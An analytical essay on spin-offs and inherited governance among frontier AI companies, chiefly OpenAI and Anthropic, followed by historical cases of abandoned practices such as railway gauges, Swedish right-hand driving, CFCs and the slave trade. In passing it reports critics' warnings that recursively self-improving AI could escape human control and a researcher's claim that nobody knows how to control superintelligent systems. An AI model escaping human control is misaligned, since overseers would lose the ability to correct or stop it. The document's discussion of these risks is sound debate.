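Economists still disagree about why the American car industry concentrated around Detroit. Klepper's *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit* (2007) uses data on every company that entered the industry from 1895 to 1966, and attributes the concentration to four successful early firms and their many successful spin-offs. *Competitors, Complementors, Parents and Places*, by Cabral, Wang and Xu, tests rival explanations. It finds that the local carriage and wagon industry was important and gives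 spin-offs only a secondary role. If carriage makers supplied skills and parts to every new car company nearby, those companies could have prospered together without inheriting much from one another.

Phillips had the sharpest test with the law firms, because he could compare spin-offs with firms in the same market that had no parent there. On average, the two groups were equally likely to appoint a woman partner. By 1996, 13.4% of the spin-offs had appointed one, compared with 12.1% of all the firms. Inheritance therefore can't explain why women partners were so rare across Silicon Valley. The causes must have been common to all the firms, such as the norms of the legal profession.

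Spin-offs from parents with a history of women partners were more likely than unrelated firms to appoint a woman partner, and those whose parents had long employed women as associates were less likely. Spin-offs whose parents had employed no women lawyers were no different from firms without a parent. A shared market can't explain this pattern unless firms from different parents also differed in some other way, such as the kinds of client they served, and Phillips adjusted for areas of practice and location. Reforming one influential firm could therefore have improved women's chances in the firms its lawyers later founded, but it would have done little for women in the rest of the market.

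## How each new AI company came to resemble the ones before it

Only a handful of companies train frontier AI models, too few for a study like Phillips's, which compared hundreds of law firms. But a lawsuit has made much of OpenAI's early correspondence public. It shows what the founders feared and promised, and how their plans changed once they saw what the work would cost.

### OpenAI's founders and Google

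In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The year before, Google had bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build AGI.

The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' emails and texts from 2015 to 2022. Some come from court documents in Musk's lawsuit, and OpenAI published others on its blog to defend itself. The messages are good evidence of what the founders wrote, but each side had reason to leave out unfavorable ones, and nobody recorded the phone calls.

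OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". Altman had proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Researchers could earn a share in Y Combinator's start-ups, so that their rewards would not depend on what they built.

The founders were competing with DeepMind from the first day. OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 after Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to all of them. Musk had insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. Two months later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

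Donors gave OpenAI's nonprofit much less than $1 billion. By OpenAI's own account, which Fortune (2024) reported, Musk contributed under $45 million and everyone else together a little over $90 million. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher then at Tesla, put DeepMind's operating expenses for 2016 alone at about $250 million, not counting computing power.

At first this gap didn't seem fatal. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, wrote in early 2016 that ideas mattered more than big clusters of computers. By June 2017 he had changed his mind. Engineers had learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of chips, and he estimated that a competitive cluster now had to be 10 to 100 times larger. In July he asked for 5,000 graphics chips in place of the existing 600, and guessed that AGI would need less than $10 billion in hardware. Nine days later Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote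 that he and Sutskever favoured keeping OpenAI a nonprofit until the end of 2017, making it a for-profit company from 2018, and later turning it into a government project.

The founders then argued about who would control the company. Musk wanted more than half the shares and initial control, though he said his control would soon shrink. Brockman and Sutskever replied in September 2017 that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, so they did not want a company in which Musk could become a dictator. They also admitted that the prospect of making money had kept them from raising this earlier. Musk ended the talks, and he left the board the following February.

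In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. OpenAI would judge whether a rival qualified.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. A year earlier, Altman had been considering a cap of 50 times. In the draft announcement, OpenAI said that it had been unable to raise enough as a nonprofit and had feared that becoming an ordinary company would mean giving up its mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

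### The board that could not keep its decision

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to go. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. The employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares.

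During the 2017 talks, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because they expected the company to matter far more than any individual once it was on course for AGI. Six years later, Sutskever was one of the directors who dismissed Altman. The board had the legal power to choose a chief executive, but it was defeated because the staff could leave rather than work for the one it chose.

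OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It kept this safeguard only after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, and removed the cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the directors and held about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft.

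In his lawsuit, Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose and sought $134 billion. A jury rejected his claims on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late, and Fortune (2026) reported that the judge agreed. Neither ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder (2026).

OpenAI says Musk agreed in 2017 that the next step was a for-profit company, and that talks failed because he wanted full control. The emails mostly support this. They also show that after the talks failed, Musk told the others to either start something of their own or continue as a nonprofit.

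### Anthropic's trust and its promise to pause

In 2021 a group of OpenAI's staff, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, left after disputes with its leaders and founded Anthropic, which they said would put safety first. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, but Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, with a duty to balance shareholders' interests against "the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Only shareholders, not the public, can sue to enforce that duty.

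In 2023 Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it describes as an independent body of five trustees, with arrangements designed to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it choose some of the directors, and eventually most of them. A large enough majority of shareholders can still change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

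That same year, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, responded that the company was shedding a "veneer of safety". She also thinks its policies have always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

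A promise to pause alone is hardest to keep when rivals are close behind, which is also when there is most reason to want everyone to pause. By 2026 Anthropic had a lot to lose. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that it raised $3.5 billion in March 2025, at a valuation of $61.5 billion, and another $13 billion that September, at $183 billion. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia committed to invest up to $15 billion, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing power on Microsoft's cloud service, three times what Sutskever had thought the hardware for AGI would cost.

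Anthropic filed confidentially for a share listing in June 2026. In the amended prospectus filed on 10 November, it told investors that it had reached its own policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall pace, not on what current models had done. Since February, however, reaching a threshold has not committed the company to stop while others continue.

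The two companies' histories compare as follows.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Founding promise | To benefit humanity, with no duty to make money | To put safety first |
| First legal form | Nonprofit (2015) | Public benefit corporation (2021) |
| Early money | About $135 million in donations | Private investment, including $580 million in 2022 |
| Guardian of the mission | The nonprofit's board, now the OpenAI Foundation's | Long-Term Benefit Trust, since 2023 |
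| Promise to hold back | Stop competing with a careful project close to AGI (2018) | Pause if safety measures fall behind (2023) |
| Main later changes | Capped profits (2019), uncapped profits (2025) | No commitment to pause alone (2026) |

### The disputes of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Several colleagues publicly supported him but stayed at the company. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

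Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* also reports that the company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and to its policy on when to slow down. Even if Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, Hubinger could still be right that nobody at the company yet knows how to control the systems it hopes to build.

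In November, ahead of the share listing, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) while warning that such AI could escape human control, of weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The organisers single out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company. They do not consider its rivals safer, and describe them as running the same race.

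In its September reply, Anthropic answered part of this by defending its safeguards and its openness about risk. It didn't explain why a company with those fears should try to be first. Critics also said Anthropic "quietly" dropped its promise to pause, a poor description given that newspapers covered it the same month.

Frank (2026) reports in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* that about 430 people had signed by the evening after publication. They include Nate Soares, whose institute opposes building superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. People with such opposed views are unlikely to want the same remedy, so the number of signatories is weak evidence for any one diagnosis. Some signatories run AI companies.

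In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). The three reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak believed the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI denies that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

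Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. The two episodes also don't show that Anthropic tolerates dissent and OpenAI doesn't, because giving an opinion in public is different from passing information to an evaluator. Both companies had used agreements that stopped some departing employees from criticising them, and both gave this up in 2024 after the agreements became public. Such clauses are common in American severance contracts, so Anthropic may not have copied them from OpenAI.

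### Three more companies

In October 2022, Musk told Altman that OpenAI's new $20 billion valuation was "a bait and switch". He incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. xAI began as a benefit corporation under Nevada law, dropped that status in 2024, and is now a subsidiary of Musk's SpaceX. Musk had once argued against making "new tools for killing people", but in February 2026 ArcaMax carried a report that SpaceX and xAI were competing in a secret Pentagon contest to develop autonomous drone swarms.

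Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. He and his partners promised to build nothing except a safe superintelligence, to avoid the distraction of products and short-term commercial pressure. They still needed computing power, and by April 2025 investors had valued the company at about $32 billion.

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines in 2025. Its chief scientist, John Schulman, had co-founded OpenAI and then worked at Anthropic. Andrew Tulloch, one of its co-founders, was at Facebook in 2016 when Brockman tried to recruit him to OpenAI, but an $800,000 pay package was the obstacle. Tulloch left Thinking Machines within a year for Meta, Facebook's parent company.

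### What people carried with them

Anthropic's founders took methods from OpenAI. Four of them had helped write *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which showed that language models improve predictably with size. Dario Amodei had also pushed for OpenAI to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer. Like Craig Johnson when he left Wilson Sonsini, they changed what they had objected to and kept much of the rest.

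Any competitor would want a method that works, so unusual forms of governance are better evidence of inheritance than shared methods are. Very few technology companies let people with no financial stake choose their directors, or publish the conditions under which they would stop developing their main product. OpenAI and Anthropic have done both. Market pressure is unlikely to have produced this, and Axios wrote that Anthropic's public duties might deter some investors.

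Even so, the idea may not have come from OpenAI. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board when they sold the company to Google in 2014, before OpenAI existed, and then spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, which Google finally refused. The founders of all three companies belonged to a circle of people who worried about AGI and read much the same books. Anthropic's trust could have come from that circle's ideas as easily as from OpenAI's nonprofit.

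Older companies have also adopted methods from newer ones. The journalist Karen Hao reports that Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019 and brought a memo arguing for larger language models. DeepMind put more resources into them after GPT-3 appeared. Staff moves have also led to litigation. xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets that a former xAI engineer had allegedly taken, but a judge found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the theft, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI has appealed.

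The founders most clearly passed on a justification for building AI. Altman argued in 2015 that AI was coming anyway and that somebody better than Google should build it. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI added that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic calls its own strategy a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, "it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier". Someone could reach this argument independently, but Anthropic's founders had worked for years at OpenAI, which gave it as its reason to exist.

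### Whether the newcomers made the race

The founders' distrust of one another is unusually well documented. Altman and Musk distrusted Google, Brockman and Sutskever distrusted Musk, and Musk came to distrust OpenAI. Each break could lead to another company competing to develop AI.

Hao's history gives some reason to think that the newcomers themselves created the competitive pressure they later cited. If so, rivalry helped produce more companies like the existing ones. She reports that neither Google nor the large Chinese companies committed fully to scaling up language models until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when Google's managers declared a "code red". OpenAI's founders had wanted to keep Google from getting there first, but their company's success made Google hurry. Anthropic had a working version of its model Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid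 starting a race, but the race started anyway.

Google would probably have joined the race eventually, even without OpenAI. Sutskever estimated in 2017 that the Google Brain team had about 100,000 graphics chips when OpenAI had 600, and Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI may have brought the race forward by one year or by ten, and there is no way to test which.

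OpenAI has since used rivalry as a legal defence. Its lawyers told the jury in Musk's case that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, The Decoder reported. They also argued that Musk had tried to hire away OpenAI's staff for his own rival company, though Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jury never reached that question.

### The price of staying at the frontier

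Capital could explain much of the likeness without any help from inheritance or distrust. The 2020 scaling paper measured a model's "loss", which is high when the model predicts text badly. When researchers used computing power *C* efficiently, the loss *L* followed roughly this rule:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), a reduction of about 11%. Each further 11% reduction takes another tenfold increase. If a company's first training run costs $10 million and it relies on computing power alone to improve, the second run costs $100 million and the third $1 billion. Better methods and cheaper chips lower these costs, but every competitor gets them too. Donations could pay for the first run and perhaps the second, but hardly the third.

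This pressure doesn't depend on who founded the company. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published a similar regularity in 2017. Meta and Alibaba weren't founded to make AI safe, but like OpenAI and Anthropic, they ended up training ever larger models at enormous cost. They are the closest comparison to Phillips's law firms without a parent, though an imperfect one, since they could read OpenAI's papers and hire its staff. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, they have nothing like a benefit trust or a controlling nonprofit. This suggests that common pressure produced the scaling, and that the unusual governance came from the founders' shared beliefs.

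The order of events at OpenAI fits too. The founders saw how much computing power they needed in the summer of 2017 and began to design a for-profit company within weeks. They needed that much only because they had decided to compete with Google. In September 2017 Altman thought he could raise tens of millions of dollars in donations, and Brockman and Sutskever thought hundreds of millions were possible. That would have paid for a respectable research institute that studied other people's models. But their original justification for starting OpenAI ruled this out, and competing at the frontier cost more than they expected to raise in donations.

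The comparison also has a selection bias that more documents could not remove. It covers only frontier AI companies, which by definition train some of the most capable models, so it leaves out any group that refused to scale up or ran out of money because it was too careful. The remaining companies would look alike in having scaled up even if most founders had resisted the pressure to do so.

### Differences that have lasted

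OpenAI and Anthropic have become more alike in legal structure. Both are now public benefit corporations, and each has a separate body with power over who sits on its board. The OpenAI Foundation, however, owns about a quarter of OpenAI and gains when the company's value rises, while Anthropic's trust is meant to keep its trustees from gaining that way. It is unknown which kind of body is more willing to act against its company's commercial interests, because Anthropic's trust has not faced a public test like the one OpenAI's board failed in 2023.

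The companies have also treated military customers differently. Anthropic objected to contract language that would have let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which limits how defence contractors and military agencies can use its products, and in June 2026 it refused to lift the label, according to Fortune (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI was supporting an entry in the drone contest that xAI and SpaceX had joined.

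Anthropic's valuation passed OpenAI's in late May 2026, during the dispute, and came close to $1 trillion, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reported. If competition wiped out every costly principle, the one behind Anthropic's refusal should have been among the first to go. The valuation counts against the strong claim that investors abandon any AI company that turns business away, although one refusal is a small sample and the company had plenty of other customers.

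### The case for a careful company at the frontier

Anthropic's supporters argue that a careful company can do more good by joining the AI race than by staying out. They say it can study the most capable models directly, set an example that rivals feel pressure to follow, and speak to governments as an expert. The argument depends on how much the extra competitor speeds everyone up.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless company has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds AGI first, and a careful one 10%. If all the companies in the race are careless, the risk is 30%. If a careful company joins and has one chance in four of being first, the risk falls to 25%:

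0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 30% = 25%

But if the extra competition makes every company hurry and raises their risk by a fifth, the total is back at 30%. If the newcomer's example also persuades its rivals to be more careful, cutting their risk from 30% to 24% before the effect of hurrying, the total is about 25%. The newcomer's effect on its rivals matters more than its own good behaviour because one of them gets there first three times in four.

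There is evidence that other companies followed Anthropic's example. An Anthropic spokesperson said in September that it was the first AI company to publish a framework for reducing catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind followed the next May. Anthropic also lists outside organisations that have tested its models, including METR and the British and American governments' AI institutes. But the British government had asked the leading companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so some of them might have published a framework without Anthropic's example.

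Rivals can also copy one another in weakening safety commitments. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its own safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Less than a year later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. Both companies might have taken greater risks without their safety frameworks, but a rule offers little protection in a race if a company can relax it when a competitor ignores it.

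A careful company can also have influence through its staff. In July 2026 employees of several AI companies asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 533 signatories from Anthropic, more than from any other company, and 330 from OpenAI. Officials may take such a request more seriously when it comes from people who build the systems. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry who later signed the statement against Anthropic, dismissed both companies' earlier talk of a slowdown as "pre-IPO marketing" in The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026). That may be true of some executives, but it is a weaker explanation for the employees' request, since many of them own shares that could lose value in a slowdown.

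The companies' spending is harder to defend. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), the columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimates that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and that the investment in them is tiny compared with what the companies spend on making their models more powerful.

The premise that AI is coming anyway is also much stronger now than when Altman wrote to Musk in 2015. Very few organisations were trying to build AGI then, and if Hao is right, most of the industry held back until ChatGPT. If a company withdrew today, several well-funded rivals would remain, partly because so many founders acted on that premise.

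To justify starting a company, founders must also assume that theirs will be the careful one. Altman and Musk believed this about OpenAI. Six years later, Anthropic's founders no longer believed this about OpenAI, and used the same argument to start a competitor.

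## Past cases in which an established path was abandoned

People have given up profitable practices and useful technologies after they were established, although those who call AI development unstoppable often assume that nobody does. Railways in the American South, Sweden's drivers, the makers of ozone-destroying chemicals and Britain's slave traders all had to abandon one, and in 1974 biologists paused a very promising line of research. The Soviet Union, by contrast, promised to give up biological weapons and secretly went on making them. These cases differ in what held the old course in place, who could change it and at what cost, whether a substitute existed, and whether anyone could verify the change.

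### Railway gauges and Swedish roads

Until 1886, most railways in the American South had rails 5 feet apart, while nearly all those elsewhere in the country used 4 feet 8½ inches. Where the two networks met, steam hoists lifted each freight car so workers could swap its wheels. This was unpopular, but a railway in the interior of the South would have lost by converting alone, because its trains would no longer have fitted its neighbours' track.

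On 31 May and 1 June 1886, workers in the southern United States took about 36 hours to narrow the gauge of 13,000 miles of track by moving one rail 3 inches inwards. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) gives much of the credit to a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, which had been fixing freight prices since 1875. The railways therefore already had a place to plan the conversion and a way to recover its cost, which Gross puts at $1.2 million or more, about $31 million in today's money. One railway spent roughly 1.6 times what the break in gauge had cost it each year, so the work would have paid for itself in under two years.

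On the shorter routes Gross studied, the railways' share of freight from the North rose from 40% to 56%, at the expense of steamships. Prices didn't fall and total shipments didn't measurably grow, so customers got faster deliveries but none of the savings. The cartel may also have been less essential to the conversion than it seems, because railways in other regions had already given up their nonstandard gauges by the early 1880s, and two major lines into the South converted before the cartel acted.

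Southern railways gained from changing gauge because their tracks then matched everyone else's. The new gauge itself probably wasn't better, since Puffert notes that engineers have usually preferred rails further apart than the standard.

Swedes drove on the left, while their neighbours drove on the right. Most Swedish cars also had the steering wheel on the left, which made it hard to see past the vehicle in front when overtaking. In 1955, 83% of voters nevertheless rejected a change to the right. Parliament approved it in 1963 by almost six to one, and the whole country changed sides early on 3 September 1967.

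In *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, David Baldwin, an American highway official, puts the cost of the switch at over 600 million kronor, about $120 million at the time. The government paid nearly all of it through a temporary vehicle tax. More than half went on converting vehicles, especially buses, whose doors opened on the wrong side. Earlier estimates were 16 million kronor in 1943, 27 million in 1946 and 215 million in 1959. Inflation explains only a small part of the increase. As in Arthur's model, each further adoption made leaving more expensive, in this case each new bus or road junction built for driving on the left.

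The planners could not let people practise driving on the right, because experiments had found that drivers who tried it and then went back to the left made more mistakes than those who had never switched. So workers put up the new signs under covers, and most of the country stopped driving for five hours while they finished the job. Fatal accidents over the next two months were well below the usual number for the season. By then 57% of Swedes favoured the change and 20% opposed it, though Baldwin wonders whether some had simply accepted it as inevitable.

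Road deaths later rose again gradually as traffic grew, although Popular Science reports that deaths per car kept falling. *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety* (Roesel, 2017) compares Sweden with a mix of other countries chosen to match its accident record after the switch. The comparison suggests that having the steering wheel on the wrong side had raised the risk by about a third. Roesel told Popular Science that an earlier change could have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966. If he is right, the voters of 1955 made a serious mistake, which was hard for them to recognize because they had never tried the alternative.

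### Chemicals that destroyed the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, hardly toxic and didn't burn, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that they could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The industry disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The protocol first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments turned the cut into a complete phase-out.

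It helped that a few large companies made most of the CFCs, and that the largest, DuPont, expected it could sell substitutes. A worldwide limit would stop its rivals from undercutting those substitutes with cheap CFCs. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so joining became more attractive as more countries joined. Rich countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones convert their factories.

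Countries have now phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, according to UNEP, the UN's environment agency. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), reports that the 2025 ozone hole was one of the least severe in over two decades. When the hole was at its worst, the air over Antarctica was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. One good year is weak evidence of recovery, since the weather affects the hole too, but the long-term trend also shows recovery. Undoing the damage will take far longer than ending production did, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, and the hole will probably not close until the 2060s.

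Scientists can check compliance by sampling the air, without needing permission to visit a country's factories. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Instruments in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell. This kind of monitoring depends on funding for the instruments. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.

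Many companies replaced ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Carbon News reports that 164 parties have ratified a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol to phase these down too, which could avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century. The original treaty also exempted ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as raw materials, on the assumption that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that emissions of these raw materials are slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

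### Abolition against the owners' wishes

In the second half of the eighteenth century, British ships carried more enslaved Africans across the Atlantic than those of any other country. Shipowners, merchants and sugar planters profited, and some of them sat in Parliament. They argued that if Britain stopped, France and other rivals would take over the trade. In 1791 the House of Commons rejected abolition by 163 votes to 88.

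Campaigners kept up the pressure with petitions and a boycott of sugar grown by enslaved people. In 1806 their allies in Parliament tried a narrower law, which banned British traders from supplying enslaved people to foreign colonies. Because Britain was at war with France, they could defend it as a way to weaken the enemy. The law ended a large part of the slave trade and left fewer people with a reason to fight for the rest. The next year the Commons voted 283 to 16 to abolish the trade entirely.

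The planters' warning about rivals was partly correct. Ships from other countries took roughly three million more Africans across the Atlantic after 1807. Britain spent decades trying to stop them with naval patrols, treaties and sometimes force. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that this campaign cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years. British planters, who could no longer buy people from Africa, now had their own reason to want the ban to apply to competitors in Cuba and Brazil.

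Slavery itself remained legal in the Caribbean colonies until 1834. An uprising in Jamaica in 1831–32 persuaded many people in Britain that slavery could not safely continue, and the electoral reform of 1832 cost its defenders seats in Parliament. Parliament still paid the owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending and roughly £25 for each of the 800,000 people they had enslaved. The enslaved people got nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838.

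Before slavery was abolished, planters could have hired free workers, but they didn't want to pay wages. Many later brought in labourers from India under restrictive contracts. Officials could check compliance fairly well because they registered enslaved people in the colonies, which made new captives harder to hide, and because plantations are hard to conceal. Abolition has lasted, but it let the owners keep their land and the compensation.

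Historians disagree about how much abolition cost Britain. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the sugar colonies were already in decline, so abolition was cheaper than it looked. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave trade was still profitable and growing when Parliament ended it, and later research mostly supports him on that point. If so, abolition is the best evidence among these cases that people can end a practice while powerful interests still profit from it. It took about half a century of campaigning, and the enslaved people, who had the strongest claim to compensation, received none.

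### Two attempts to restrain biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might create a new disease by accident. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Researchers seem to have complied, although nobody could force them to. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. One rule required weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory.

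The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research on recombinant DNA, issued guidelines for it in 1976. It relaxed them over the following years, as experience suggested the early fears had been exaggerated. The guidelines did not bind private companies, though many followed them voluntarily. In 1977, a laboratory in San Francisco broke them by using a ring of bacterial DNA that officials had not yet certified. The laboratory said it had destroyed the results.

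This was an easy change to make. It delayed some experiments by several months, only a few laboratories could do the work, and a scientist who ignored the pause risked losing colleagues' respect and later government grants. Little money was at stake yet, since Genentech, the first major company to use the technique, opened only in 1976. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, an article from AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology and AI, suggests that scientific communities have unusual influence early in a technology's development. Asilomar supports that idea, but it is much weaker evidence that scientists could pause a field after companies have invested billions in it.

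Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was building laboratories to use the same techniques for weapons. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty bans making or keeping such weapons but has no inspectors, and the main formal remedy against a suspected violator is a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Much of the secret weapons programme worked under cover of Biopreparat, a civilian organisation that was set up soon after the signing and grew to employ tens of thousands of people.

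In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty, partly because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, so having a substitute was not enough. Soviet officials may have doubted that the Americans had stopped, and they had no reliable way to check. Vaccine laboratories and weapons laboratories use much of the same equipment, which makes cheating hard to detect from outside.

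### Who gains by refusing to switch

| Case | What held the old course in place | Who could change it | Cost | Substitute | Could others check? | Did the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern railway gauge, 1886 | Track had to match neighbouring lines | The railways, through a cartel | At least $1.2 million | The standard gauge | Yes | Yes |
| Driving in Sweden, 1967 | Drivers had to match one another | Parliament | About $120 million | Driving on the right | Yes | Yes |
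| Ozone-destroying chemicals, from 1987 | Cheap products and existing equipment | Governments, helped by a few large producers | Billions of dollars | Yes, but some heat the climate | Mostly, from the air | Yes, with some breaches |
| British slave trade and slavery, 1807–1838 | Profit, property law and political influence | Parliament, under pressure from campaigners and revolts | £20 million to owners, plus the naval campaign | Paid or indentured labour | Mostly | Yes, in law |
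| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Competition between scientists | A few leading biologists and their funders | Months of delay | Safer methods | Partly | The pause ended as planned, and rules replaced it |
| Soviet biological weapons, after 1972 | Military rivalry and secrecy | Soviet leaders | Giving up a weapon | Nuclear weapons | No | The programme continued in secret |

One way to tell a coordination problem from a conflict is to ask whether anyone would gain by refusing to switch once everyone else had. A Swede who still drove on the left would have risked a head-on collision. A railway that kept its rails 5 feet apart would have lost its through traffic. Neither change needed much policing, because refusing was worse than going along. The difficulty was getting everyone to move on the same day and paying for the work.

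Each party that complies with a ban may increase the reward for cheating. A factory that kept selling CFCs after its competitors stopped would have had the market to itself, as would a slave trader, and biological weapons give a state a bigger advantage if its enemies have none. Somebody therefore has to detect and punish cheats, or pay them enough to stop. The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions and money, the British Parliament compensated slave owners and sent warships after foreign traders, and the Biological Weapons Convention had almost no comparable measures.

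Most real cases mix the two. Steamship companies lost business when the railways converted, and Swedish bus operators would have fought the switch much harder if the government hadn't paid for the doors. In both cases the winners could easily afford to cover the losers' costs. By any fair reckoning, the people who gained most from the abolition of slavery could not, because they owned almost nothing.

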